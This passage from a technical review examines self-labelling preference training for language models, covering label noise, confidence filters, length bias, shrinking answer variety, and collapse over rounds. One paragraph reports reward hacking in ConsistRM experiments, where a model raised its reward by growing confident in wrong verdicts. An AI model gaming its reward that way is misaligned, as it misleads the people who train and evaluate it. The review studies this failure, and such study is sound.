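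The size of the seed matters as much. The probe is the only separate scorer here that has worked on ordinary pairs with a few hundred labels, and a full reward model may need far more. Lee and colleagues ran SSRM with only 611 gold labels. On Mistral-7B, it got a length-controlled win rate of 14.9%, below the 17.0% from DPO on the seed alone and the 18.2% from Kim and colleagues' self-labelling. On Llama-3-8B, SSRM did best, with 14.9% against 13.4% for self-labelling and 12.1% for DPO. These differences are close to the noise, so the results give no reason to train a separate reward model on such a small seed. There is good evidence that SSRM works with tens of thousands of labels.

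The choice should also depend on where the unlabelled answers come from. The implicit reward did well on its own model's answers in Chen and colleagues' test but badly on other models' answers in the RMGAP benchmark. These results favour a separate scorer for a pool of existing pairs, and the implicit reward for a loop in which the model writes its own answers, provided the model has learned enough from the seed.

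A small scorer saves computing time if the pairs already exist. Labelling an answer by implicit reward takes two passes through a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the current parameters and one with the reference parameters. A scorer with half a billion parameters labels it in one pass, using about one twenty-eighth of the computation. The saving matters less in a loop that generates new answers, because generating them takes most of the time.

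A fixed scorer can also become less accurate as the language model's answers change, although the experiments with PairRM and Skywork-Reward gave only mixed evidence of this. SSRM doesn't have this problem while its pool stays the same, but its final scorer may if someone uses it to label a changing model's answers.

To measure the scorer's accuracy after each round, people can label a small random sample of the current model's answer pairs and check how often the scorer agrees with them. If agreement drops by more than chance would explain, they can add part of that sample to the scorer's training data, as long as they keep the rest aside for checking.

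## Wrong labels and the methods that limit them

If a labeller agrees with people on 70% of pairs, the harm done by the other 30% depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Random errors can fall on any pair, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button. Systematic errors recur on pairs of the same kind, as when a model picks the longer answer whenever both look competent. More data reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones, which a self-annotation loop can make worse.

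### What a label with random errors is worth

Suppose a person would prefer answer 1 with probability $p$, and a pseudo-label matches the person's choice with probability $a$, whatever the pair. The pseudo-label then names answer 1 with probability

$$q = a\,p+(1-a)(1-p)=\tfrac12+(2a-1)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

The errors shrink the distance from 50% by a factor of $2a-1$. At 75% accuracy that factor is a half, so a 60% preference looks like a 55% one. Measuring half the signal equally well takes four times as many labels, because the standard error falls only with the square root of their number. A label of accuracy $a$ is therefore worth about $(2a-1)^2$ of a clean one:

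| Accuracy | Worth of one label | Labels needed to equal one clean label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 25 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1.6 |

The rule holds for weak preferences, where $p$ is near 50%, but it overstates how much information noisy labels carry about strong ones. If 95% of people prefer the same answer, a label with 75% accuracy carries only 6% as much information about the difference in scores as a clean label, because the random errors outnumber the rare dissenting votes that show how strong the preference is.

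Random errors leave the ranking intact as long as $a$ is above 50%, because $q$ then lies on the same side of 50% as $p$. A model with enough of these labels still learns which answer people prefer, but with too little confidence.

### When the labeller repeats its mistakes

Chen and colleagues found that an implicit reward agreed with GPT-4 on about 70% of its own model's answers. If SPA's labels were that accurate and their errors independent, its 58,000 pseudo-labels would be as useful as about 9,300 clean ones, several times the 2,000 seed labels it started with. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because one family of models made all the labels, and a model that mislabels one pair tends to mislabel similar pairs in the same way.

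Even a slight tendency of this kind is costly. If the errors of any two labels have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ labels count for only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones on the question they share, such as how much length should matter. With $\rho=0.01$, 1,000 labels count for 91 and 58,000 count for 100. No further increase in $n$ gets past 100.

A labeller that always picks the longer answer is 75% accurate in a pool where the longer answer is better 75% of the time. A labeller that errs at random on 25% of pairs has the same overall accuracy, but the first labeller is wrong on every pair where the shorter answer is better. A model trained on the first labeller's labels learns to prefer longer answers, and more labels strengthen that preference. Checking accuracy separately on pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter one is better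 would reveal the difference between the two labellers.

### How training makes a mistake more confident

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes self-labelling as two alternating steps that reduce the same loss. With the model fixed, the labelling step gives each pair the label with the lower DPO loss, which always marks the answer with the higher implicit reward as preferred. With the labels fixed, the training step changes the model to reduce the loss further. The paper proves that this procedure converges, because both steps reduce a loss that can't fall below zero. But that loss measures only how well the model fits its own labels and any example answers in the training data. The proof doesn't use gold preference labels, so it applies equally to a model that settles on preferring long answers and one that settles on preferring good answers.

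A single mistake can be followed through the steps. Let $m$ be the labelled winner's lead in implicit reward. The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big]=-(1-\sigma(m))$$

so training always pushes the lead upwards. Suppose the model wrongly prefers an answer by 0.4, a confidence of 60%. If each round adds 0.5 to the lead on pairs of this kind, confidence rises to 71% after one round and 80% after two. A filter at 0.8, the threshold in SSRM, would have stopped the mistake at first but now lets it through. The pairs don't have to be the same ones, because the model carries its preference over to new prompts.

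With a fixed reference model, the push weakens as confidence grows, from 0.40 at 60% confidence to 0.05 at 95%. SPA resets the training reference at the start of each round, which returns every pair's training lead to zero and the push to 0.50. The labelling reference stays at the initial model, so confidence in the labels keeps accumulating. At the start of a new round, a wrong label therefore gets the same push whether the model is confident in it or barely prefers it.

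Wang and colleagues worry particularly about pairs of equally good answers. The labeller has to pick a winner, and the choice may be nearly random. Training on that choice still creates a preference, which then decides later, similar pairs, so a random error can become systematic.

Gold labels can counteract the drift if they stay in the training data, but pseudo-labels easily outweigh a small seed set. If 2,000 gold labels and 58,000 pseudo-labels are both spread evenly over the kinds of pair, each kind has 29 pseudo-labels for every gold label. Giving gold labels more weight helps. RLTHF does this by repeating each human label four times, but that is far from enough at a ratio of 29 to 1.

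### What a confidence filter gains and loses

Dropping doubtful labels improves accuracy and reduces the amount of data. Suppose a labeller is right on 70% of all pairs and on 80% of the half it is most confident about, which means it is right on 60% of the other half. If the errors are random within each half, the rule for noisy labels gives:

| Treatment | Information per original pair |
|---|---|
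| Train on all pairs equally | $0.4^2=0.16$ |
| Train on the confident half | $0.5\times0.6^2=0.18$ |
| Train on all pairs, weighted by $2a-1$ | $0.5\times0.6^2+0.5\times0.2^2=0.20$ |

Dropping the doubtful half of the labels works better than weighting all labels equally, because that half adds nearly as much noise as signal. Keeping it at one third of the other half's weight works better still, because even labels that are 60% accurate carry some information. Afzali and colleagues gave each pair a weight that equals $2a-1$ if the labeller's confidence matches its accuracy, which may explain why their weighting did better than either cut-off they tried.

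The advantage of filtering is easily lost, because the confident half has to be at least 78.3% accurate just to match training on everything. A checking set of 450 pairs puts 225 in that half, which gives a standard error of 2.7 points, too large to distinguish 78% from 80%. Strict filters are worse, since keeping only the top tenth of pairs yields at most 0.10 even if every kept label is right. Filtering shortens training, but generating and labelling the discarded answers has already taken most of the computing time.

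The sums also count all pairs as equally useful, but the pairs a model labels confidently are mostly easy ones. Suppose a fifth of the pool consists of hard cases, such as two fluent answers that differ in one fact. If the filter keeps 60% of the easy pairs and 10% of the hard ones, it keeps half the pool. The share of hard cases falls from 20% to 4%, so the model trains mainly on distinctions it can already make.

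The hard cases that remain aren't a representative sample either. If the labeller has a systematic error, they include the pairs it labels wrongly with high confidence.

Filtering within groups limits the loss of coverage. Prompts can be grouped by topic, or pairs by difference in length, before keeping the most confident half of each group. Recording the mix of groups before and after filtering takes little effort, and any group that nearly vanishes is a good candidate for the next human labels.

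### SPA's softened labels

SPA keeps all its pairs and trains less firmly on the doubtful ones. During each round's training, it computes the probability that the model in training gives to each pair's label. For the least confident 10%, it replaces the usual loss with

$$-\big[0.9\log p_\theta(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)+0.1\log p_\theta(y_l\succ y_w\mid x)\big]$$

This is label smoothing, which makes the loss lowest at 90% confidence in the label, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as confidence approaches 100%. Kim and colleagues set the cut-off for the lowest tenth using the confidence on the 50 most recent samples. They start smoothing only after a fifth of the training steps. Some delay is necessary because the model starts each round identical to its reference, so its confidence is 50% on every pair.

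Smoothing has a small effect. When the model gives a label a 50% probability, smoothing reduces the push towards that label from 0.5 to 0.4. With a tenth of pairs affected, the total push falls by about 2%.

The second component addresses an obvious weakness. The model that looks for wrong labels starts the round as the very model that assigned them, so it shares most of their errors. Kim and colleagues approximate a more strongly trained model by extrapolation. If $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the raw scores that the current and reference models give to possible next tokens, they compute

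$$h_{\tilde\theta}=(1+\lambda)\,h_\theta-\lambda\,h_{\text{ref}}$$

with $\lambda$ at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in the three rounds. If training has raised a token's score from 1.0 to 1.4, the extrapolated score at $\lambda=1/2$ is 1.6. SPA then uses the extrapolated model's confidence to pick the tenth of labels to soften. DPO training already computes both sets of scores, so this needs no extra passes through a model.

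Whether extrapolation gives an independent opinion is less clear. It stretches every change in the model's scores since the start of the round by the same factor. If the stretched scores were already log-probabilities, every pair's lead would grow by 50% at $\lambda=1/2$, and the least confident tenth would contain the same pairs as before. The selection changes only because the scores must be rescaled to make the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to one. This rescaling subtracts zero or more at every token, and subtracts more where the model has changed more. Long answers tend to lose more because they have more tokens. The detector may therefore soften more of the labels that favour long answers and act partly as a length correction, but Kim and colleagues don't test this.

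They did measure the two components after three rounds:

| Version of SPA | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No softening | 14.41% | 19.91% | 6.86 |
| Smoothing, without extrapolation | 14.70% | 19.94% | 7.09 |
| Smoothing, with extrapolation | 15.39% | 21.13% | 6.94 |

Together, the two components add 0.98 points to the length-controlled win rate. When Kim and colleagues repeated a two-round version of SPA with different seed sets, that rate varied by 2.6 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Each row of the table is a single run, so the ordering could change with another seed. The raw win rate varied by only 0.3 points between seed sets, so its rise of 1.2 points is more convincing, but the raw rate doesn't correct for length. On MT-Bench, adding the extrapolation lowered the score.

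Smoothing adds almost no compute and probably does no harm, so there is little reason to leave it out. But SPA kept most of its gain over seed training without smoothing, so smoothing is unlikely to make up for a poor labeller.

### Training against the worst case

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, present a more pessimistic method, SSAPO. The set-up follows SPA, with the same 2,000 seed labels, the same three batches of prompts and a model that ranks its own answers. The training step differs. An imaginary opponent first alters the data, within a limit, so as to make the model's loss as high as possible, and the model then trains against that worst case. (In game theory, a Stackelberg game is one in which one player commits to a move and the other responds.)

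The opponent acts on margins rather than on text or labels. A pair's margin $\xi$ is the labelled winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, and the DPO loss is $\ell(\xi)=\log(1+e^{-\xi})$. The opponent may move the margins by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, which is a limit on the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. Moving one margin in every hundred by 1 uses a budget of 0.01. Training then solves

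$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\alpha:\,W_1(\alpha,\hat\alpha_\theta)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\alpha}[\ell(\xi)]$$

where $\hat\alpha_\theta$ is the distribution of margins under the current model and $\alpha$ the opponent's altered version.

### Why the worst case can reduce to ordinary DPO

If margins can take any value, Lemma 3.1 of the paper gives the inner maximum exactly:

$$\max_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\alpha}[\ell(\xi)]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(\hat\xi_i)+\varepsilon$$

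This is the ordinary DPO loss plus a constant. The slope of $\ell$ is never steeper than −1, so moving margins by $\varepsilon$ on average can't raise the mean loss by more than $\varepsilon$. The opponent can get arbitrarily close to that limit by moving a tiny share of the data very far. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it can move one ten-thousandth of the data from a margin of 0 to −100. The loss on that data rises from 0.69 to 100, which adds 0.0099 to the mean.

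Adding $\varepsilon$ changes neither the gradient nor the best model, because $\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on the model. Worst-case training without limits on the margin therefore has the same optimum as DPO on the same labels, including the wrong ones.

Chu and colleagues acknowledge the closed form but argue that real pipelines don't fit the unrestricted case, partly because they clip margins. However, the paper derives its theoretical guarantees for the unrestricted case. According to one guarantee, under a large shift in the data, the robust model's regret (its shortfall against the best possible model) can be many times smaller than the DPO model's. But by the lemma, the two models' objectives differ only by a constant in that case, so the advantage can't exist there.

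### What the window and the approximation add

The practical form of SSAPO confines margins to a window, for instance from slightly below the lowest observed margin to slightly above the highest. This prevents long moves, and the opponent's best use of its budget then depends on where the margins lie. With a window from −2 to 2, moving a margin from 2 to −2 raises the loss by 0.50 per unit, while moving one from −1 to −2 raises it by 0.81. The opponent therefore starts with pairs whose margins are already low. The added loss now varies with the model, so the optimum can differ from DPO's.

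This difference may not help. The model supports the labels of low-margin pairs least, so these pairs probably include more wrong labels than average. Treating their margins as even lower makes training push harder on those labels, while SPA's smoothing reduces that push.

SSAPO also approximates the curved loss by $K$ straight lines that touch it from below, usually six. This makes the opponent's problem finite, so a standard solver can handle it, and using more lines brings the answer closer to the exact one. The lines give no protection by themselves, because without the window, and with the lines fixed, the worst case would add $\varepsilon$ times the steepest line's slope, which is again a constant.

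There is a further problem in how the solution enters training. For each pair $i$, the solver returns a set of shares $s_{ik}$, one for each line, and the distances by which to move the margin. The published algorithm then multiplies the pair's loss by

$$w_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{ik}$$

But the solver's constraints require these shares to add up to 1 for every pair, so every weight is 1 and the update as printed is ordinary DPO. The distances could still affect training through an optional penalty that pulls each margin towards its worst-case value. The released code may differ from the printed algorithm, so anyone using SSAPO should check how the code uses the solver's output in the loss.

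### What SSAPO's experiments show about noise

On Mistral-7B, Chu and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 24.44%, compared with 15.39% for SPA. With $\varepsilon=0$, which turns off the worst-case step, they got 19.76%. That version should be nearly the same procedure as SPA without softened labels, which scored 14.41%. About half of the lead over SPA therefore comes from something other than the worst-case step.

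The remaining half is hard to interpret because the results vary so much between experiments. Raising the number of lines from six to seven should make the approximation more accurate, but it lowered the win rate from 23.20% to 19.05%, which Chu and colleagues attribute to an unstable solver. They also split the pairs into groups to keep the computation manageable. Increasing the group size from 100 to 300 raised the win rate from 13.70% to 16.95%, but solver time rose from 45 minutes to over ten hours. The other runs also use groups of 100 by default, so those experiments must have differed in some other setting too.

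In the most direct test of noise, Chu and colleagues reversed a quarter of the seed labels. By the rule for random errors, that makes the 2,000 labels about as informative as 500 clean ones. Mistral's length-controlled rate fell from 26.90% to 19.70%, but Llama-3-8B's rose from 33.33% to 43.74%. They suggest that the noise keeps Llama from overfitting the seed. The ten-point gain could also be chance variation between runs, in which case Mistral's smaller fall could be too. They didn't run DPO or SPA on the same corrupted seed, so the test can't show whether SSAPO tolerates wrong labels better than those methods.

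### Comparing one round's labels with the last

Another way to find doubtful labels is to look for disagreement. CREAM has the current model write several answers to a prompt, then ranks them twice by implicit reward, once with the current model and once with the model from the previous round. Answers of similar quality are likely to change places between the two rankings, while clearly better ones should stay ahead. The method turns the agreement between the rankings into a consistency rate $C$ and trains on

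$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{label})+(1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{reversed label})$$

If $C$ is 0.8, the loss is lowest when the model gives the label an 80% probability. SPA's smoothing has the same form, but it fixes the target at 90% for a tenth of the pairs, while CREAM estimates the target from the labeller's stability.

Wang and colleagues derive this loss from a penalty on overconfidence. Adding $\lambda$ times a term that pulls the predicted preference towards 50% is equivalent to using soft labels with $C=(1+\lambda)/(1+2\lambda)$. $C$ is 1 when $\lambda=0$ and 2/3 when $\lambda=1$. As $\lambda$ grows, $C$ approaches 1/2, where the label has no influence.

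The researchers developed CREAM for models of about 7 billion parameters, in which they had seen the gains from self-rewarding fade after several rounds. They report that CREAM performed better on a series of language benchmarks than self-rewarding without the check, and that its rewards were more consistent. The benchmark performance is better evidence than the consistency, because a labeller can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

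How much agreement proves depends on how far the two labellers share their mistakes. Suppose each is right on 70% of pairs:

| Share of the first labeller's mistakes that the second repeats | Pairs on which they agree | Accuracy where they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 58% | 84% |
| 80% | 88% | 73% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% |

Agreement between labellers is a good sign of accuracy when their errors are independent, but weak evidence when they share errors and so agree on nearly everything. Models from neighbouring rounds share a seed, a starting model and most of their training, so they probably belong near the bottom of the table. Where available, an external reward model from another family would be a more independent check.

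### Votes and memory in ConsistRM

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, extend the comparison to a pair's whole history. They train a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two answers before naming the better one. Each time a pair comes up in training:

1. The model judges it eight times. A verdict for the first answer counts as −1 and a verdict for the second as +1, and the average is the current vote.
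2. The procedure averages the pair's earlier pseudo-labels, beginning with one from the untrained model.
3. It adds the two averages. The sign of the sum is the new pseudo-label, and a sum of zero leaves the pair out for now.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards each verdict with +1 if it matches the pseudo-label and −1 if it doesn't. Matching verdicts get an extra 0.1 if their critiques closely resemble the others.

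The history steadies the labels but also makes early mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the untrained model wrongly labelled a pair +1. If seven of the eight new verdicts are −1, the current vote is −0.75, the sum is +0.25, and the wrong label stays. Even a unanimous vote only brings the sum to zero. Training makes only four passes over the data, so there are few chances to overturn a first label.

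Liang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 models with five benchmarks of preference accuracy. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on gold labels | 72.5% |
| Majority vote of current verdicts as the label | 71.7% |
| ConsistRM | 73.5% |
| ConsistRM without the similarity reward | 72.2% |
| ConsistRM without current votes | 72.3% |
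| ConsistRM without the history | 70.4% |

ConsistRM's lead over gold labels comes from the similarity reward, which the gold-label run didn't have. Without it, the pseudo-labels did about as well as gold ones. The history matters most in this comparison, and removing it left the model slightly worse than it was before training.

The pseudo-labels' agreement with gold labels rose from 80.25% to 91.50% over 320 training steps. By the rule for random errors, that would raise the worth of each label from 0.37 to 0.69 of a clean label. Liang and colleagues call the remaining mistakes false consistency. When they removed the wrongly labelled pairs and retrained, the benchmark average changed from 73.5% to 73.3%, so the mistakes did no visible harm at that error rate.

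The experiments used human labels to choose the data, although the paper describes the method as free of them. Liang and colleagues discarded every pair on which all eight of the model's initial verdicts matched the gold label, which left 12,098 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. This removes easy pairs and keeps hard ones, roughly the opposite of what a confidence filter does. It also requires a gold label for every pair in the original pool. Someone without those labels could drop all unanimous pairs, but that would also remove the unanimous mistakes and might change the accuracy figures.

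Liang and colleagues also found that rewarding confidence directly can lower accuracy. When they replaced the 4-billion-parameter model's similarity reward with a measure of how confidently it produced the words of its critique, average accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 68.2% to about 65.4%. They attribute the drop to reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its reward by becoming more confident in wrong verdicts.

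### Why a consistent labeller can still be wrong

A consistency check can only find errors that change when the conditions of the check change. Repeated sampling reveals verdicts that depend on chance, and comparing rounds reveals preferences that are still changing between rounds of training. Swapping the order of the answers reveals a bias towards whichever comes first, which is common enough to be worth testing for. Liang and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if it was right in both orders. By that measure, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 50.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, and ConsistRM raised the score to 56.1%.

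A labeller that prefers long answers passes all three checks because it picks the longer answer in every sample, in every round and in either order. CREAM gives its labels a high consistency rate and nearly full weight. Under ConsistRM, its votes agree with its history, so the wrong label becomes harder to change each time the pair comes up.

People have to find such errors, and the most useful labels to check are the model's most confident ones. Someone running the loop can draw 100 pairs at random from those with an average confidence of 95% and have people label them without seeing the model's choice. If the confidence is justified, people should agree with the model on about 95 pairs, give or take two or three, or somewhat fewer because people also make mistakes. Even allowing for those mistakes, agreement on only 75 would be a clear warning that the model is overconfident. These 100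 labels should be kept out of the ordinary checking set, because a score on confident pairs doesn't apply to the rest.

The disagreements then show whether the errors have a pattern. If the model chose the longer answer in 22 of 25 disagreements, but in only about half of all the pairs, length is the likely cause. More pseudo-labels won't correct this bias. Correcting it requires either gold labels on pairs where the shorter answer is better, with enough weight that the pseudo-labels don't outweigh them, or a length penalty like the one in DICE.

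## How the model changes over rounds, and when to stop

Each round changes the model that writes and labels the next round's answers, so a loop can drift even if its first labels were good. Published loops mostly improve the model for two or three rounds. After that, the gains tend to shrink or turn into losses, some of which don't show up in a win rate.

### SPA round by round

Kim and colleagues measured Mistral-7B after every stage of SPA, although they give no answer length for the last round.

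| Stage | Training data | Average answer (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 901 | 7.58% | 4.72% |
| After the seed | 2,000 labelled pairs | 1,802 | 9.03% | 7.68% |
| After round 1 | 8,000 prompts | 2,150 | 11.88% | 12.95% |
| After round 2 | 20,000 prompts | 2,749 | 16.23% | 19.94% |
| After round 3 | 30,000 prompts | – | 15.39% | 21.13% |

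The length-controlled win rate peaked after round 2, then fell by 0.84 points in round 3. That fall is smaller than the 2.6-point spread between seed sets, so round 3 may not have made the model worse. But round 3 used more than half of the prompts and, at the reported speed, 15 to 18 hours of computing, with no measurable gain.

The rounds grow in size, so it is hard to see from the table how early the gains began to shrink. Per 10,000 prompts, the length-controlled rate rose by 3.6 points in round 1 and 2.2 points in round 2, then fell by 0.3 points in round 3.

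The raw win rate kept rising. Unlike the length-controlled rate, it includes the advantage that longer answers have with the judge, so a growing gap between the two suggests that answers are getting longer. After seed training, the raw rate was 1.4 points below the length-controlled rate. After rounds 1, 2 and 3, it was 1.1, 3.7 and 5.7 points above, so answers probably kept getting longer in round 3. The pattern is stronger on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where two rounds raised the raw rate from 25.39% to 34.84% but the length-controlled rate by less than a point.

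Kim and colleagues didn't apply one stopping rule to all their models. With the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, they saw no clear improvement beyond round 2 and published the result of round 1. Its length-controlled rate was 9.10%, up from 7.02% after training on the seed data. They ran Llama-3 and Phi-3 for two rounds because Mistral had stopped improving at that point, yet their main result for Mistral comes from round 3. Someone starting a new loop can't tell from these choices how many rounds to plan.

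### Longer answers

Training on the gold seed labels doubled the average answer length before the model had labelled anything. Self-labelling can continue this growth because the implicit reward is higher for longer answers in a style that training has made more probable, and training on the model's own labels makes that style even more probable.

SPA's limit of 300 tokens, about 900 characters, didn't stop this. The limit applies only to the answers the model writes for training, and its benchmark answers averaged two to three times that length, so many training answers were probably cut off. If a cut-off answer is labelled as better than a finished one, training makes the model less likely to end its answers early. The text beyond the limit, which might have counted against the longer answer, is never part of the comparison. Some training code adds an end marker to cut-off answers, which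 would change this effect, so anyone copying the limit should check whether their code does this.

Kim and colleagues also tested a length penalty like the one in DICE. With the penalty, the average answer after two rounds was 2,448 characters instead of 2,749, about a third less growth since the seed. The length-controlled win rate was 14.46% instead of 16.23%, about a quarter less gain from the loop, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

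In DICE, the same kind of penalty raised the length-controlled rate by more than five points. One possible reason for the difference is SPA's token limit. If both answers reach the limit, they have nearly the same length, and the penalty can't affect the label. DICE also chose the best and worst of 16 answers, so a length bias could have a larger effect.

Longer answers also contain more claims that can be wrong. Kim and colleagues print several answers to show that SPA makes them more detailed and informative. When asked who Larry Page is, the model before preference training correctly wrote that he had graduated from the University of Michigan. SPA's answer is several times longer and wrongly attributes that degree to Stanford. One example can't establish a trend, but a length-controlled win rate wouldn't reveal this problem, because it adjusts for length and doesn't check facts.

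### Less varied answers

Preference training makes a model more likely to write the answers labelled as preferred. If the model also assigns the labels, it can repeatedly favour what it already tends to write.

The clearest case is the simplified loop in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, where an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model $\pi_t$. Putting that reward into the formula behind DPO, with $\pi_t$ as the reference, gives

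$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

If a model gives two answers to a prompt 60% and 40% of the time, and $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and then rescales them. The more common answer rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. The chance that two samples differ falls from 48% to 7%, even if the answers are equally good. At $\beta=0.1$, the formula would raise the more common answer to 99% in one round, although a single pass of training probably leaves it well below that.

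SPA subtracts the initial model's log-probability when it assigns labels, which makes them less self-confirming, but the labels can still favour styles that later training has made more common.

Training a model only on the answers it rates highest can eventually make it worse than when it started. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, a different group from the one behind CREAM) had Llama-3.1-8B rate its own answers and then imitate the highest-rated ones, without using any rejected answers. The length-controlled win rate rose from 8.73% to 9.58% in two rounds, then fell to 8.82% and 6.63%. They attributed the decline to overfitting. They didn't measure how varied the answers were, so a loss of variety is only one possible cause.

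### Rise and collapse on coding problems

The sharpest decline comes from reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming, with a reward of one if a solution passed the grader and zero otherwise. In a single run, the pass rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps and fell to nearly zero by step 200.

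An external program gave the reward in Lin's experiment, so self-confirming labels can't explain why the model's reward fell when training was supposed to increase it. This makes the result relevant to preference loops, although Lin didn't study one or test DPO. Lin attributes the drop to continued training narrowing the model around a few brittle patterns and overwriting its broader coding ability. This remains a hypothesis because the experiment didn't measure variety directly.

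A penalty for moving away from a reference model didn't help. Lin ran three 50-step stages, each starting from the previous stage's final model. Without a penalty, the stages ended at pass rates of 6%, 75% and 22%. With a penalty of 0.05, they ended at 7%, 10% and 8%. Lin suggests that the penalty kept each stage close to the damaged model it started from. SPA also changes its training reference every round, so the same could happen there.

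In the main experiments, Lin trained for ten stages of 20 steps each. The pass rate fell by an average of 17 or 18 points between a stage's peak and its end, and about 78% of that drop came in a single step. A check at the end of each stage would detect the drop only after it had happened.

Part of this pattern may be noise. If a pass rate had no trend but varied by nine points from step to step, the highest of 20 readings would still exceed the last by about 17 points on average, and the drop would often look sudden. Other results from the same study also suggest large swings. When Lin resumed training from the model at step 50, its pass rate averaged only 27% over the next 20 steps but ended at 81%. After five stages, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.3% on one test set and 41.5% on another, though Lin says the two aren't directly comparable. The collapse in the long training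 run is still too large to be ordinary noise, but it is only one run.

Stopping early helped despite the noise. Under the rule, each stage started from the best model of the previous stage and lasted three steps longer than that stage had needed to peak, within a range of 8 to 20 steps. Three runs ended at 22.2% on average, compared with 11.8% for five runs with fixed stages. Lin reports a total of about 51 steps, compared with 165 for the fixed stages, but ten stages of at least 8 steps would take at least 80, so the size of the saving is uncertain. The rule didn't remove the risk of collapse. When Lin combined it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt, one of three runs still fell to zero in the last stage after doing well in the ninth.

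For a preference loop, the practical lesson is to save several models within each round and run the cheap checks on all of them.

### Differences that shrink

A preference pair teaches less when its two answers are nearly alike. For a labelled winner $y_w$ with a lead $m$ in implicit reward over $y_l$, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

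The term in brackets is the change that would make the winner more probable minus the change that would make the loser more probable. These changes almost cancel when the two answers are paraphrases. Wang and colleagues prove that, under a smoothness assumption, the size of this term is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The gradient therefore goes to zero as the representations converge.

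The theorem explains why training might stall, but it doesn't predict the kind of collapse Lin saw. Smaller gradients don't necessarily mean smaller updates either, because common optimisers such as AdamW, which SPA uses, adjust the step to the typical size of the gradient. Noise is probably the more serious problem. Suppose the better answer leads by one point on a quality scale and a judge's score for each answer has a random error of about one point. The judge picks the better answer 76% of the time. If the lead shrinks to a ninth of a point, the judge is right 53% of the time, and by the rule for random errors each label is worth about 1/70 of what it was.

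Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write seven answers to each prompt, score them itself, and train on the best and worst. Over four rounds, the difference in quality between those two answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

The difference may be smaller because the answers have become more alike, or because the model has become worse at picking the best and worst. The rising similarity supports the first explanation but doesn't exclude the second.

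The model kept improving for longer than one would expect from a vanishing gradient. Its length-controlled win rate was 13.29%, 17.00%, 17.54% and 19.92% after rounds one through four. In the last round, its MT-Bench score fell from 5.74 to 5.66, and its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, fell from 9.4 to 8.8, a drop within the margin of error.

To keep the two answers apart, Wang and colleagues bring back the model from before the first round:

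1. The initial and current models each write seven answers, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. A temporary copy of the current model trains on these pairs and writes seven more answers.
4. If the current model scores one of the new answers above the preferred one, the new answer replaces it.
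5. The current model trains on the final pairs.

Two rounds of this procedure, which take about as much computing as four ordinary rounds, raised the length-controlled win rate to 27.94%. Four rounds without the temporary model reached 25.73%, so the initial model's answers account for most of the gain over ordinary self-rewarding. The procedure may also encourage longer answers, because the initial model's answers were shorter, averaging 1,324 characters. The final model's answers averaged 2,063 characters, compared with 1,882 for ordinary self-rewarding.

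### Skills outside the target

Repeated training on general conversation also changes parameters that the model uses for mathematics and code. The loss helps preserve those skills only if the prompts require them. Even with such prompts, the model may label a confident explanation as better than a correct result.

SPA's average MT-Bench score rose with each round, but its results in mathematics and coding were weak. Kim and colleagues show this only in a chart. They note that others working on alignment have seen the same pattern and suggest that these subjects may need a different kind of training. MT-Bench has only ten mathematics conversations, so a few bad answers can change the mathematics score.

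Wang and colleagues found no such loss in their self-rewarding run:

| Test | Before the loop | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 53.0% | 53.2% | 54.6% | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Science questions (ARC) | 53.1% | 53.8% | 54.1% | 53.9% | 53.8% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 50.5% | 51.6% | 51.8% | 51.9% | 51.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 22.0% | 23.2% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 23.8% |

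The changes are small. The gain on HumanEval is three more problems solved out of 164. But the mathematics test has more than 1,300 questions and would probably have revealed a serious decline. Loss of skills is therefore a risk to measure in each loop, though not every loop causes it.

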